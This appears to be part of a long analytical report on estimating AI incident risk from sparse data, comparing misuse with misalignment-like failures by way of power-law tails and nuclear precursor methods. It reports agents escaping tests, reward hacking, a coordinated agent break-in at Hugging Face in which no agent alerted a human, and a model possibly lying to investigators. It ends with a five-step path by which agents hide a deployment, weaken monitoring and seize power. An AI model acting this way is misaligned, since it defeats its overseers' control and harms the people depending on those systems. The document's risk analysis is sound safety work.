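The first eight deaths are the ones that could plausibly go in either group.

| Where the eight disputed deaths go | Misuse | Misalignment-like | Accident or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Misalignment-like failure | 2 | 8 | 1 |
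| Accident or unclear | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Misalignment looks worse than misuse on deaths only in the second row. That result could easily change, because the count omits killings over which nobody sued OpenAI. Adding nine deaths caused by people who had used a chatbot to plan an attack would make misuse look worse again. The physical harm scale doesn't help with this comparison, because one death and ten deaths are both rated Substantial.

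A single ranking also requires weighing deaths against money. At $10 million per death, the eight disputed deaths would add $80 million to the misalignment side, still far below the FBI's $893.3 million. The deaths would equal that figure if each were valued at about $112 million. Without a dollar value for each death, the second placement gives no single ranking, because misuse looks worse on money and misalignment looks worse on deaths.

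Causation is uncertain however these cases are classified. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed clear signs of possible suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. NPR calculated that this is about 1.35 million of 900 million users, a figure cited in Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides*. If users died by suicide at roughly the world average of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 81,000 of the 900 million would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few lawsuits can show that ChatGPT behaved badly in particular conversations, but not whether it has raised or lowered that number.

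### How reporting distorts the comparison

Reporting bias arises when some harmful events are more likely than others to enter the record. Researchers can rarely measure it, but they can for self-driving cars, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report any collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025.

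The monthly counts in the two records were barely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. Shifting one record by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into phases, such as rapid expansion, using each record separately. The labels agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a simpler relative of the statistic used to test CLTR's scores, is therefore:

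κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

This is barely better than chance. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper describes the period as 85 months, but it spans 74 on the calendar. With either number, the correlation is plausibly between about −0.1 and 0.3, which is weak at best.

The comparison shows that the database is a poor guide to how often collisions happen. According to Booth, journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of that coverage to the database. The database may still be a good guide to the worst collisions, because journalists are more likely to cover a death than minor damage. If so, it makes the average incident look more severe than it is, and the same is probably true for misuse.

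Misalignment-like failures face an additional barrier to public reporting, because often only the developer can see them. Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The episodes included failed attempts, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

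If the report is right, the public record omits most misalignment-like failures and greatly overstates their average severity. Suppose developers find 20,000 episodes, of which 100 did some harm, and publish the 40 worst. Every published episode would be harmful, compared with 0.5% of all episodes. Full disclosure would make misalignment look much more common but milder on average. The worst case would look worse only if developers were withholding an incident more serious than the Hugging Face one, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the most severe the company had seen.

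Outsiders have few ways to check that claim. Booth notes that the European Union and California require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), in January 2025 the US government cut its Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats.

The record of misuse also has gaps. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 have involved an unknown AI developer. Fraud victims can still complain to the police or the FBI without knowing which tool the criminals used, but few people outside a laboratory could complain about an agent that misbehaved in a test. The record therefore probably undercounts misalignment-like failures more than it undercounts frauds, though the unrecorded harm from misuse may well be greater.

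### How missing exposure data distorts it

Even a complete list of incidents would not show which kind of AI use is more dangerous, because that also depends on how much each kind of use occurs. The following numbers are invented.

| | Fraud attempts using AI | Runs by agents with wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Harmful outcomes | 20,000 (1 in 500) | 20 (1 in 5,000) |
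| Average loss | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Total loss | $800 million | $20 million |
| Loss per use | $80 | $200 |

The agents' failure rate is a tenth of the frauds' success rate, and their total losses are one-fortieth as large, but the average loss per agent run is two and a half times the average loss per fraud attempt. If companies increased these runs to 10 million without making them safer, the agents would cause $2 billion in losses, more than the fraud did. If the same 20 failures had come from a billion runs, the average loss per run would be only two cents.

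How severe a harm looks depends on the denominator. A bank that wants to know how dangerous a fraud attempt is should divide losses by attempts, while a developer comparing all the risks of its product should divide both kinds of harm by total use. If the 10 million fraud attempts were part of 10 billion uses of AI, the loss from fraud would be eight cents per use, compared with $80 per attempt.

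Self-driving cars are another case where better data helps. Abraham and colleagues report that from December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was almost flat, while the number per million miles driven fell by an average of 0.023 a month. They suggest that the incidents reflect more driving rather than greater danger. Their data are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because random variation alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (*p* = 0.274).

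The few published rates for agents come from unusual tests. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but the task was impossible to solve without escaping. Applying that rate to ordinary office work would greatly exaggerate the danger.

Laboratories conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, according to Mills's sources. If 20,000 problematic episodes came from 200,000 runs, agents misbehaved in up to 10% of them, but if they came from 10 million runs, the share was at most 0.2%. Developers could narrow this range by publishing the number of runs alongside incident counts, preferably with separate figures for agents that had access to live systems.

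## What small samples can say about the largest events

Better exposure data would give rates for the incidents that have happened, but the record contains no AI catastrophe. How reassuring that is depends on how many incidents there are, what people measured and how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The calculations below assume that past and future incidents come from one unchanging process. AI systems are changing fast, so this assumption makes the record seem more informative about the future than it is. Even with this assumption, the largest events remain very uncertain.

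### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a share *p* of recorded incidents is of some very severe kind. If incidents are independent, the chance that *n* of them include no severe one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%. Any larger share would make a clean record of *n* incidents less likely than that. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

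When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

None of the 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected scored 9, the top of their scale, so the share of such incidents that deserve a 9 could be as high as 3/698, or 0.43%. None of METR's 44 incidents involved an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so the share of such incidents that involve either behaviour could be as high as 3/44, or about 7%.

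These bounds are consistent with many severe incidents. According to Sina, the Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the CLTR count, recorded 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. If 0.43% of the 338 incidents deserved a 9, there would be one or two a month. Showing that the share is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 incidents with no 9s, which would take more than seven years to accumulate at 11.3 a day.

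Both bounds describe shares of recorded incidents, not of agent runs. They can't be converted into a risk per run because the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of runs are both unknown.

The bounds also apply only to incidents collected in the same way. METR, for example, left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so its 7% figure does not cover incidents from those tests.

The formula is also valid only for independent incidents, and these may not be fully independent. Many of the 698 involve the same few models, which may fail repeatedly for the same reason. If the 698 carried only as much information as 70 independent incidents, the bound would be 4.3% instead of 0.43%.

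### The chance of a new record

A clean record can also make people overconfident about the worst incident so far. Take *n* past incidents and *m* future ones, and assume for now that no two are equally severe. If the process is unchanging, each of the *n* + *m* incidents is equally likely to be the worst. Since *m* of them are in the future, the chance that the future ones include a new maximum is:

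*m* / (*n* + *m*)

After ten incidents, for example, the chance that the next five include a new maximum is 5/15, or one in three. The formula works for any distribution of severity because it uses only the order of the incidents.

Sina reports that the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. If that total includes the original 698, then 966 came later, and the chance that they included a new maximum was 966/1,664, or 58%. Sina's headline and Eastern Eye instead give 1,664 as the total for 2026 alone. Between 319 and 633 of the original incidents date from that year, so there would then be between 1,031 and 1,345 later ones, and the chance would rise to between 60% and 66%.

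An incident more severe than any before it was therefore more likely than not, even if agents had become no more dangerous. At 11.3 incidents a day, another year would add about 4,100 to the 1,664, with a 71% chance that one of the new incidents would be the most severe yet. When the number of incidents is growing this fast, a new maximum is weak evidence that incidents are getting worse.

Tied scores complicate the calculation. CLTR's scale has only whole numbers, and the highest score in the original collection was a single 8. Another 8 would equal that record, and only a 9 would break it. Because ties are possible, the chance of breaking the record is at most 58%, and the chance of equalling or breaking it is at least 58%.

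Those two chances can be very different. Suppose 1 in 700 incidents deserves an 8 and 1 in 5,000 deserves a 9. Then 966 incidents have about an 18% chance of including at least one 9, and about a 79% chance of including at least one 8 or 9. If someone had already recorded a 9, no later incident could set a new maximum on this scale, however bad it was. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also used only one score for each post, so a single mistaken score could create an apparent record.

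The record rule doesn't give the size of the new maximum. The next record fraud might exceed Arup's $25.6 million loss by a dollar or by a billion dollars. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how quickly losses become rarer as they grow.

### Two kinds of tail

In a power-law tail, a loss ten times as large is always rarer by the same factor. Among losses above a threshold *x*₀, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

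P(loss > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)ᵅ

The lower the exponent α, the more slowly the tail thins and the more common huge losses are. With an exponent of 1.2, about one in 16 losses above the threshold is more than ten times the threshold, compared with one in 100 for an exponent of 2. If the exponent is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of a growing sample then tends to keep rising, because sooner or later a loss arrives that outweighs most of the earlier ones.

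Power laws have the same shape at every scale. If the exponent is 1.2 and a loss breaks the old record, the chance that it is at least ten times the old record is about 6%, whether that record was $1 million or $100 million. (This holds only while the power law does, and for fraud it must break down at the limit of what victims can pay.)

The usual alternative to a power law is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Each tenfold increase in size then makes a loss rarer by a larger factor than the previous increase did. Over the sizes common enough to observe, the two distributions can look almost the same. The table compares a power law with a lognormal whose median is the threshold. I chose the lognormal's spread so that the two agree at ten times the threshold.

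| Size of loss | Share of losses above the threshold: power law, exponent 1.2 | Share of losses above the threshold: lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times the threshold | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| More than 100 times | 1 in 250 | 1 in 5,000 |
| More than 1,000 times | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40 million |

With a threshold of $1 million, a billion-dollar loss is 10,000 times as likely under one curve as under the other. Yet a sample of ten losses would probably contain at most one above $10 million, and would give almost no basis for choosing between the curves.

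### What ten losses can show

Even someone who knew that the tail was a power law would have to estimate the exponent. The Hill estimator does this from *k* losses above the threshold:

α̂ = *k* / Σ ln(*xᵢ*/*x*₀)

The estimate α̂ is the number of losses, *k*, divided by the sum of their log ratios to the threshold. Under a power law, the log ratios have a mean of 1/α and a standard deviation of the same size, so their average has a relative error of about 1/√*k*. The estimate is the reciprocal of that average and has about the same relative error, which makes its standard error roughly α̂/√*k*.

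Suppose ten companies each lose more than $1 million. Their losses, in millions of dollars, are 1.05, 1.15, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4, 3.2, 5.0 and 13.5. The log ratios add up to 8.33, so the estimated exponent is 10/8.33, or 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√10, or 0.38, and the 95% interval is:

1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.38 ≈ 0.46 to 1.94

At the lower end of that interval, a loss above $1 million has about a 4% chance of exceeding $1 billion. At the upper end, the chance is about 1 in 680,000. The ten losses are consistent with both figures, which differ by a factor of nearly 30,000.

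The interval is approximate because the errors are not quite symmetrical with so few losses. An exact calculation for a power law gives 0.58 to 2.05. The chance of a billion-dollar loss then ranges from about 1.9% to 0.00007%, which is hardly more useful than the approximate range.

One missing incident can also change the estimate greatly. If the company that lost $13.5 million had not reported its loss, the estimated exponent would be 1.57 and the chance of a billion-dollar loss would fall from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 52,000. If an eleventh company had reported a loss of $100 million, the exponent would be 0.85 and the chance would rise to about 1 in 360. Reporting bias therefore affects estimates of the tail more than a simple count of incidents, because the tail estimate depends heavily on the largest losses.

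The real data on AI are more limited than the data in this invented example. The record includes eight AI fraud losses above $1 million (Arup, the six thefts itemised in the US indictment and the Singapore case), and prosecutors, police and journalists chose which ones to publicise. Misalignment-like failures have only two usable loss figures, one of which is my rough estimate of response costs. With two losses, the Hill estimator is useless because its standard error is 71% of the estimate and the 95% interval includes zero.

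The FBI probably has the best data on AI fraud, but it publishes totals instead of individual losses. Suppose 1,000 of its 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 involved losses above $100,000, and their estimated exponent was also 1.2. The interval would be 1.13 to 1.27. If the tail was a power law, the chance that a given loss in this group exceeded $100 million would be between 1 in 6,600 and 1 in 2,400. The FBI could make a rough version of this calculation possible, without identifying any victim, by publishing the number of complaints in each range of losses.

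### Why scores cannot replace losses

CLTR's 698 scores cannot go into the Hill estimator, even though there are far more of them than the eight losses. The estimator uses ratios between values, and the scores only rank incidents by severity. A loss of $8 million is 1.6 times a loss of $5 million, but an incident with a score of 8 is not 1.6 times as severe as one with a score of 5.

If someone used the scores anyway, with 5 as the threshold, the estimated exponent would be about 18. Relabelling scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would keep the incidents in the same order but lower the exponent to about 1.4. The new labels alone would change the estimate from one that makes extreme events practically impossible to one that makes them a serious concern.

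Levels with dollar limits are more useful, provided that the ratings are accurate. In the MIT tracker's export, 332 of 1,498 incidents have a financial rating above 1, and ten have a rating of 5. On the related scale, those ratings start at $10,000 and $100 billion. If the tracker uses the same limits, the implied exponent is:

ln(332/10) ÷ ln($100 billion/$10,000) ≈ 0.22

A loss ten times as large would then be only about 1.6 times as rare, and 3% of losses above $10,000 would exceed $100 billion. This is implausible, which adds to the doubts about the ten highest ratings.

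### The exponent in RiskNet

One large dataset of AI incidents has a published power-law exponent, but the exponent describes news coverage. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find AI incidents in hundreds of millions of news records, mostly in English and Chinese. It grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents and fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident.

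About 30% of the incidents had one report, the average was 4.87, and the most-reported incident had 151. The exponent summarises how unevenly the media cover AI incidents. It would measure harm only if ten times as many reports reliably meant ten times as much harm, and there is little reason to expect that.

The exponent of 2.53, which measures coverage, may not be comparable with the α used above. Some researchers give the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than α. If 2.53 is a density exponent, the comparable figure is 1.53, and an incident with ten times as many reports would be 34 times as rare, instead of 339 times.

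The method may also have undercounted reports of the largest incidents. For each report, the software ran two searches for others about the same incident, and each search returned 150 candidates. The largest incident has 151 reports, exactly one report plus 150 candidates. This may be a coincidence, since the two searches together could return up to 300 candidates, but the software may have split the most heavily covered incidents into several parts. In a test on incidents whose reports people had already matched, it produced 476 groups where there should have been 351. Splitting makes the largest incidents look smaller and adds small ones, so the true tail of news coverage could be heavier than the fitted one.

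RiskNet's risk levels do not solve the problem either, because they do not measure how much harm an incident did. They come from the EU AI Act, which classifies uses of AI by how strictly the law should regulate them. The model Zhang and colleagues used to label the full dataset chose the correct level, out of four, in 54% of test incidents.

### Terrorist attacks

Researchers in other fields have longer records and better measures of harm, such as deaths. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event. Clauset and Woodard fitted power laws and other tail distributions to a global database of attacks, and estimated an 11–35% chance that at least one attack of that size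 or larger would have happened since 1968.

An event six times the size of the previous record was therefore unlikely but not extraordinary. If the tail is a power law with an exponent of 1.2, about 12% of record-breaking events are at least six times as large as the previous record. Treating the largest attack before 2001 as a practical maximum would have been a bad mistake, even if the underlying process had not changed.

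Clauset and Woodard's upper figure is three times their lower one, even though they had decades of data with a death toll for each attack and were asking about an event of a size that had already occurred. It is much harder to use a few selected losses to estimate the chance of an AI incident far larger than any so far.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) raises two objections to this kind of forecast. One is that history alone predicts rare human events poorly. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on past frequencies would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley.

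This example is stronger evidence against treating a past frequency of zero as a forecast than against using history at all. No president had been killed in the 75 years since 1789, so the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 4% a year, or an average of 1.6 killings in 40 years. At that rate, the chance of three or more is about 22%. A forecaster using the rule would not have predicted the killings, but would have had reason not to rule them out.

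The other objection is that the events may not be independent. Terrorist attacks come in clusters, and models in which one attack temporarily raises the chance of others fit the patterns well. AI incidents can cluster too. Grok users saw each other's requests, and OpenAI's agents shared methods on a message board. The roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in should count as much closer to one observation than to 700. Treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

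### Data breaches

Cyber losses are more like the AI cases, but published studies disagree about the shape of the distribution's tail. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied the number of people whose personal records each breach exposed. They found a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, low enough for the theoretical average to be infinite. At that exponent, about 1 in 125 breaches above the minimum size where the power law applies would be more than 1,000 times that size.

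Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found instead that data breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution. They also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches in a decade of US data, despite the public impression that breaches were getting worse. When sizes vary this much, a few huge breaches close together can look like a trend.

Specialists with long lists of breaches can still reach different conclusions about the tail, so the handful of AI-assisted thefts that developers have described cannot settle the question. Both studies also counted exposed records, and converting those counts into financial losses would add another large uncertainty, as the Mexican case showed.

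### Wars

The record of wars goes back two centuries, but large wars are rare. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson's theory that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Wars between states since 1823 with more than 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law very well. Smaller wars did not fit the same one, which suggests that they may arise somewhat differently.

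Almost all recorded AI incidents are small. If small and large incidents have different causes, a thousand cases of an agent deleting a folder might be no help in estimating the chance that an agent shuts down a hospital. Excluding the small incidents avoids this problem but removes most of the sample.

A broader definition gives a larger sample but mixes different kinds of events. Clauset notes that civil wars are about three times as numerous as interstate wars, so adding them would quadruple the sample, but they may follow a different pattern. Combining deepfake frauds with runaway agents to get a larger AI sample would involve the same trade-off.

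Clauset found that the "long peace", the relative absence of very large wars since the Second World War, would have to last nearly 100 more years before anyone could distinguish it from a run of good luck. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites Cirillo and Taleb's conclusion that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless because large wars are so far apart.

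People have misread a quiet period before. The same review quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining and that Europe had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace. The First World War began 56 years later. Most of the agent incidents that caused harm outside a test date from July 2025 or later, a period less than a twentieth as long as the peace Buckle described.

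## Near misses and changing systems as evidence about the future

The process behind AI incidents has changed since 2023. Developers have released more capable models, users have let agents work on live databases and company servers, and banks, hosting firms and AI developers have changed their defences. An average over the whole period can therefore be too high or too low for the present. Studying near misses one at a time avoids part of this problem but requires probabilities that nobody has measured for AI.

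### An average over two different periods

In this invented example, agents become better behaved while their users give them wider permissions.

| | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Runs in which an agent exceeds its limits | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of those runs that harm a live system | 1% | 20% | 7% |
| Harmful incidents | 10 | 100 | 110 |
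| Average loss per incident | $10,000 | $100,000 | $91,800 |
| Loss per run | $0.10 | $10 | $5.05 |

Agents became half as likely to exceed their limits, but the loss per run rose a hundredfold, from $0.10 to $10. A count of misbehaviour alone would suggest that agents had become safer. The average loss over the four years, $5.05 per run, is about half the current figure. Even the current figure is a good forecast only if losses stop changing. Another hundredfold rise over the next two years would bring the loss to $1,000 per run.

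An average can also make a system look more dangerous than it has become. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies events at nuclear plants that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports two early estimates of how often such damage would occur. The estimate based on events from 1969 to 1979 was 2.3 cases per 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year). The estimate based on events from 1980 and 1981, after the accident at Three Mile Island had led to many changes at plants, was 0.16. A simple average over the 13 calendar years would be about 2.0, or 12 times the estimate for the last two years.

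Near misses did not become less frequent as the risk fell. Analysts selected 169 events from the first 11 years (about 15 a year) and 58 from the next two (about 29 a year), though more reactors were running in the later period. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures. The analysts used the same selection criteria for both periods, so this comparison is fairer than most. But Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the later reports, because the NRC kept changing its criteria and models.

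### How change affects misuse

As with fraud, better AI can help an intruder simply by making more attempts possible. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* points out that most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face achieved nothing, but a few successful chains of actions were enough. Criminals could use agents in the same way. Suppose each attempt to enter a company's network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, whether a person or an agent makes it. A person who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in, while agents that make 5,000 attempts have about a 99% chance.

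Defences can change the result just as much. If the company fixes enough flaws to cut each attempt's chance of success to 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of those 5,000 attempts succeeds is only about 5%. The past rate of intrusions reflects the balance between attack and defence at the time, so it does not show which side will improve faster.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president of strategic futures, worries that criminals will deliberately deploy swarms of agents with help that OpenAI's agents lacked. If he is right, the record of misuse before July 2026 is a poor guide to future misuse, because it contains few attacks of this kind.

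The same article compares the break-in with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the internet. The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which started with four part-time workers, but a worldwide network of such teams took more than 15 years to develop. An accident can therefore improve defences against later deliberate attacks, but perhaps not quickly enough to help against AI systems that change within months.

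The balance between attack and defence will also vary by victim. Recorded Future expects large technology companies to be better able to run defensive agents than smaller organisations, which may come to depend on managed services. A fall in successful attacks on large companies could hide a rise in attacks on everyone else.

### How change affects misalignment

With misalignment, the developer influences both the danger and the defence. A company can release a new model to all its users at once or add monitoring everywhere at once, so the rate of failures may change suddenly rather than gradually. For instance, data from earlier models could not have shown the effect of the persistence training that OpenAI gave the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

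AI systems with wider permissions can do more harm each time they fail, but better training could make failures rarer, and better monitoring could shorten them. Better monitoring will also increase the number of recorded incidents, so that number can rise even when harm is falling.

In early 2026, METR assessed the risk of rogue deployments and expected their plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. Such an assessment applies only to the models and safeguards it examined, and may need replacing before a year of incident data accumulates.

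### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to wait for a useful sample, so they study events that did no damage but could have under slightly different circumstances. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) notes that other high-hazard industries, including aviation and chemicals, do the same.

A nuclear precursor is an event that brought a plant closer to core damage. Analysts establish what failed, list the barriers that still stood, and estimate the chance that all of those would have failed too. NRC (1999) describes this as mapping the observed failures onto accident sequences in a risk model. For one sequence with three remaining barriers, the calculation is:

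P(disaster | near miss) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃

Here *q*₁ is the chance that the first remaining barrier fails, *q*₂ is the chance that the second fails once the first has failed, and *q*₃ is the chance that the third fails once the first two have failed. If each is 10%, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. But barriers often share a weakness, such as reliance on the same power supply. If the first failure raises the chance of each later one to 50%, the chance of disaster is 1 in 40.

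A 1985 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows what such an estimate involves. The reactor shut down with one of its two main water-supply pumps stopped and the other unavailable. An operator then mistakenly cut off the emergency supply as well, and a relief valve failed to close properly. Operators prevented core damage by closing a backup valve, restoring the emergency supply and using another pump to reduce the pressure. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of core damage after those failures at about 1 in 100. The NRC calls an event a precursor if that chance is at least about 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

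The method gives very different weights to events that a simple count would treat as equal. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) found that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of the two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Most events carry even less risk. The NRC's initial screening removed 141 of the 165 reports that plants filed in 2024.

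The risk estimate applies to the plant as it was at the time. When the NRC reviewed events from 1982 and 1983 more than a decade later, it acknowledged that changes to plants might have made some of those events much less likely, or even impossible. Similarly, an agent that repeated the PocketOS deletion would now do less damage, because Railway has made such deletions reversible.

### Applying the method to two AI near misses

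The same questions are useful for AI incidents, even without numbers. The table applies them to the Hugging Face break-in and the attempted $2.85 million fraud against a New York investment bank. The disaster being considered in each case has to be specific, because different barriers prevent different outcomes. Here the disasters are harmful code reaching Hugging Face's customers and the bank permanently losing the money.

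| Case | Barrier | What happened | Chance of failure next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | An agent alerts a person | No agent did, in about 1,300 records | Apparently very high for these agents |
| Break-in | The agents do not try to harm customers | Their known code change only sent a signal back | Unknown |
| Break-in | The agents stop by themselves | Most stopped on 12 July | Unknown, as is the reason they stopped |
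| Break-in | Hugging Face rejects the code | It closed the proposal | Unknown, with one observation |
| Break-in | Hugging Face removes the agents | It locked out the rest on 13 July | Unknown, with one observation |
| Fraud | The employee refuses to pay | The employee authorised the payment | Unknown |
| Fraud | The back office stops the payment | It did | Unknown, with one observation |
| Fraud | Another bank freezes the money | Not needed | Perhaps 42%, from the FBI's recovery figures |

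The first row comes from Globaia's *Already Happening*, which reports that three to six agents considered alerting a human but none did. The third comes from 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, which says that most of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped at once and that nobody knows why. Analysts cannot estimate how reliable a barrier is without understanding why it worked. The agents may have stopped because of some limit on the experiment, which would probably work again, or because of a coincidence, which would not.

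One success also gives very little information about a barrier. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a barrier that held in its only trial could still fail up to 95% of the time. A second success would lower that bound only to 78%. Hugging Face could learn much more by planting harmful proposals of its own and recording how many its reviewers accept.

The fraud is easier to analyse because some data exist on its last barrier. If the bank's back office misses one fraudulent payment in ten and the FBI's 42% applies, the expected permanent loss from another attempt that gets this far is $2.85 million × 0.1 × 0.42, or about $120,000. If it misses half, the expected loss is about $600,000. The bank could narrow this range by comparing the number of frauds its back office stopped with the number it discovered later.

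Nuclear regulators are better placed to learn from near misses than people studying AI incidents. US law requires nuclear plants to report events, resident inspectors would probably notice a missing report, and analysts have detailed models of each plant. Most AI developers' disclosures are voluntary, and nobody has a comparable model of how agents and company defences interact.

The NRC also leaves security-related reports out of its precursor programme. Unlike a failed pump, a fraudster looks for a way around the next barrier, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Because they look for the weakest point, failure rates from ordinary operation underestimate how often they will get past a barrier. The nuclear method is better suited to accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

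An early warning sign helps only if someone recognises it in time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that, as early as 13 May, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers. Researchers found no evidence that this led to a breach. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who discovered the activity, said catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, though OpenAI's first repair of its package store in July stopped the agents for only a few days.

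### Why many small incidents may not predict a large one

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, published a ratio that many safety programmes still use. He wrote that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers often took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in the same proportion.

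Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, disputed this in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody could check the ratio against Heinrich's original records, and serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, for example, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Measures that prevent falls and cuts do little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

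There is no reason to expect CLTR's 698 incidents to follow Heinrich's ratio, under which about two of them would be major. Backups that limit the harm from careless deletions, for example, would not stop a group of agents from attacking another company.

Some small incidents share a cause with larger ones. The Hugging Face break-in began as cheating on a test, like many harmless incidents, but impossible tasks, a shared message board and training in persistence made it more serious. A count of incidents that combine several of these conditions is a better guide to future serious incidents than a total that includes every case of a chatbot disobeying instructions.

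### Halfway to a takeover, or a failure of containment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, made the most alarming forecast based on the break-in. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her own opinion, not the investigators' joint conclusion.

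Two days later, Cotra added an explanation. The typical reward hack six months earlier involved one agent that edited its tests or opened a file of answers. In July, over 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents. Her path from there to a takeover has roughly five steps:

1. Agents make another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception, and try hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company.
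2. They succeed in establishing it.
3. They bring in newer models and weaken the company's security and monitoring.
4. The company hands over so much work that the agents control it and the development of later AI systems.
5. Governments and armed forces depend on those systems, which lets the agents seize power.

Cotra gives a timetable only for the second step. She expects that agents will probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She calls the progression from there to a takeover plausible but gives no date or probability for it.

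"More than 50% of the way" describes progress toward takeover, not the probability of it. The chance of completing all five steps is 59% if each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, 3% if each has a 50% chance, and about 1 in 3,000 if each has a 20% chance. The break-in provides some evidence about the first two steps but almost none about the last two, which depend on how companies and governments behave. The steps are connected, because agents able to hide from a company's monitoring would probably be better at weakening it. Estimates that ignore this connection would be too low.

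The size of the first jump is uncertain too. Cotra compared an incident that investigators had studied closely with earlier cases that mostly came from public documents, so similar cooperation might have gone unnoticed before. Platformer also quotes the investigators' warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied to them when it analysed the records. There was still a jump despite both problems, because the message board exists regardless of what the model reported, and 1,200 cooperating agents are a large change from one agent editing a test.

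Cotra may have understated the danger in one respect. Patel (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that the investigation did not cover the later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems. He finds that takeover even more concerning, and it is also closer to the path Cotra describes, because that path starts inside an AI company.

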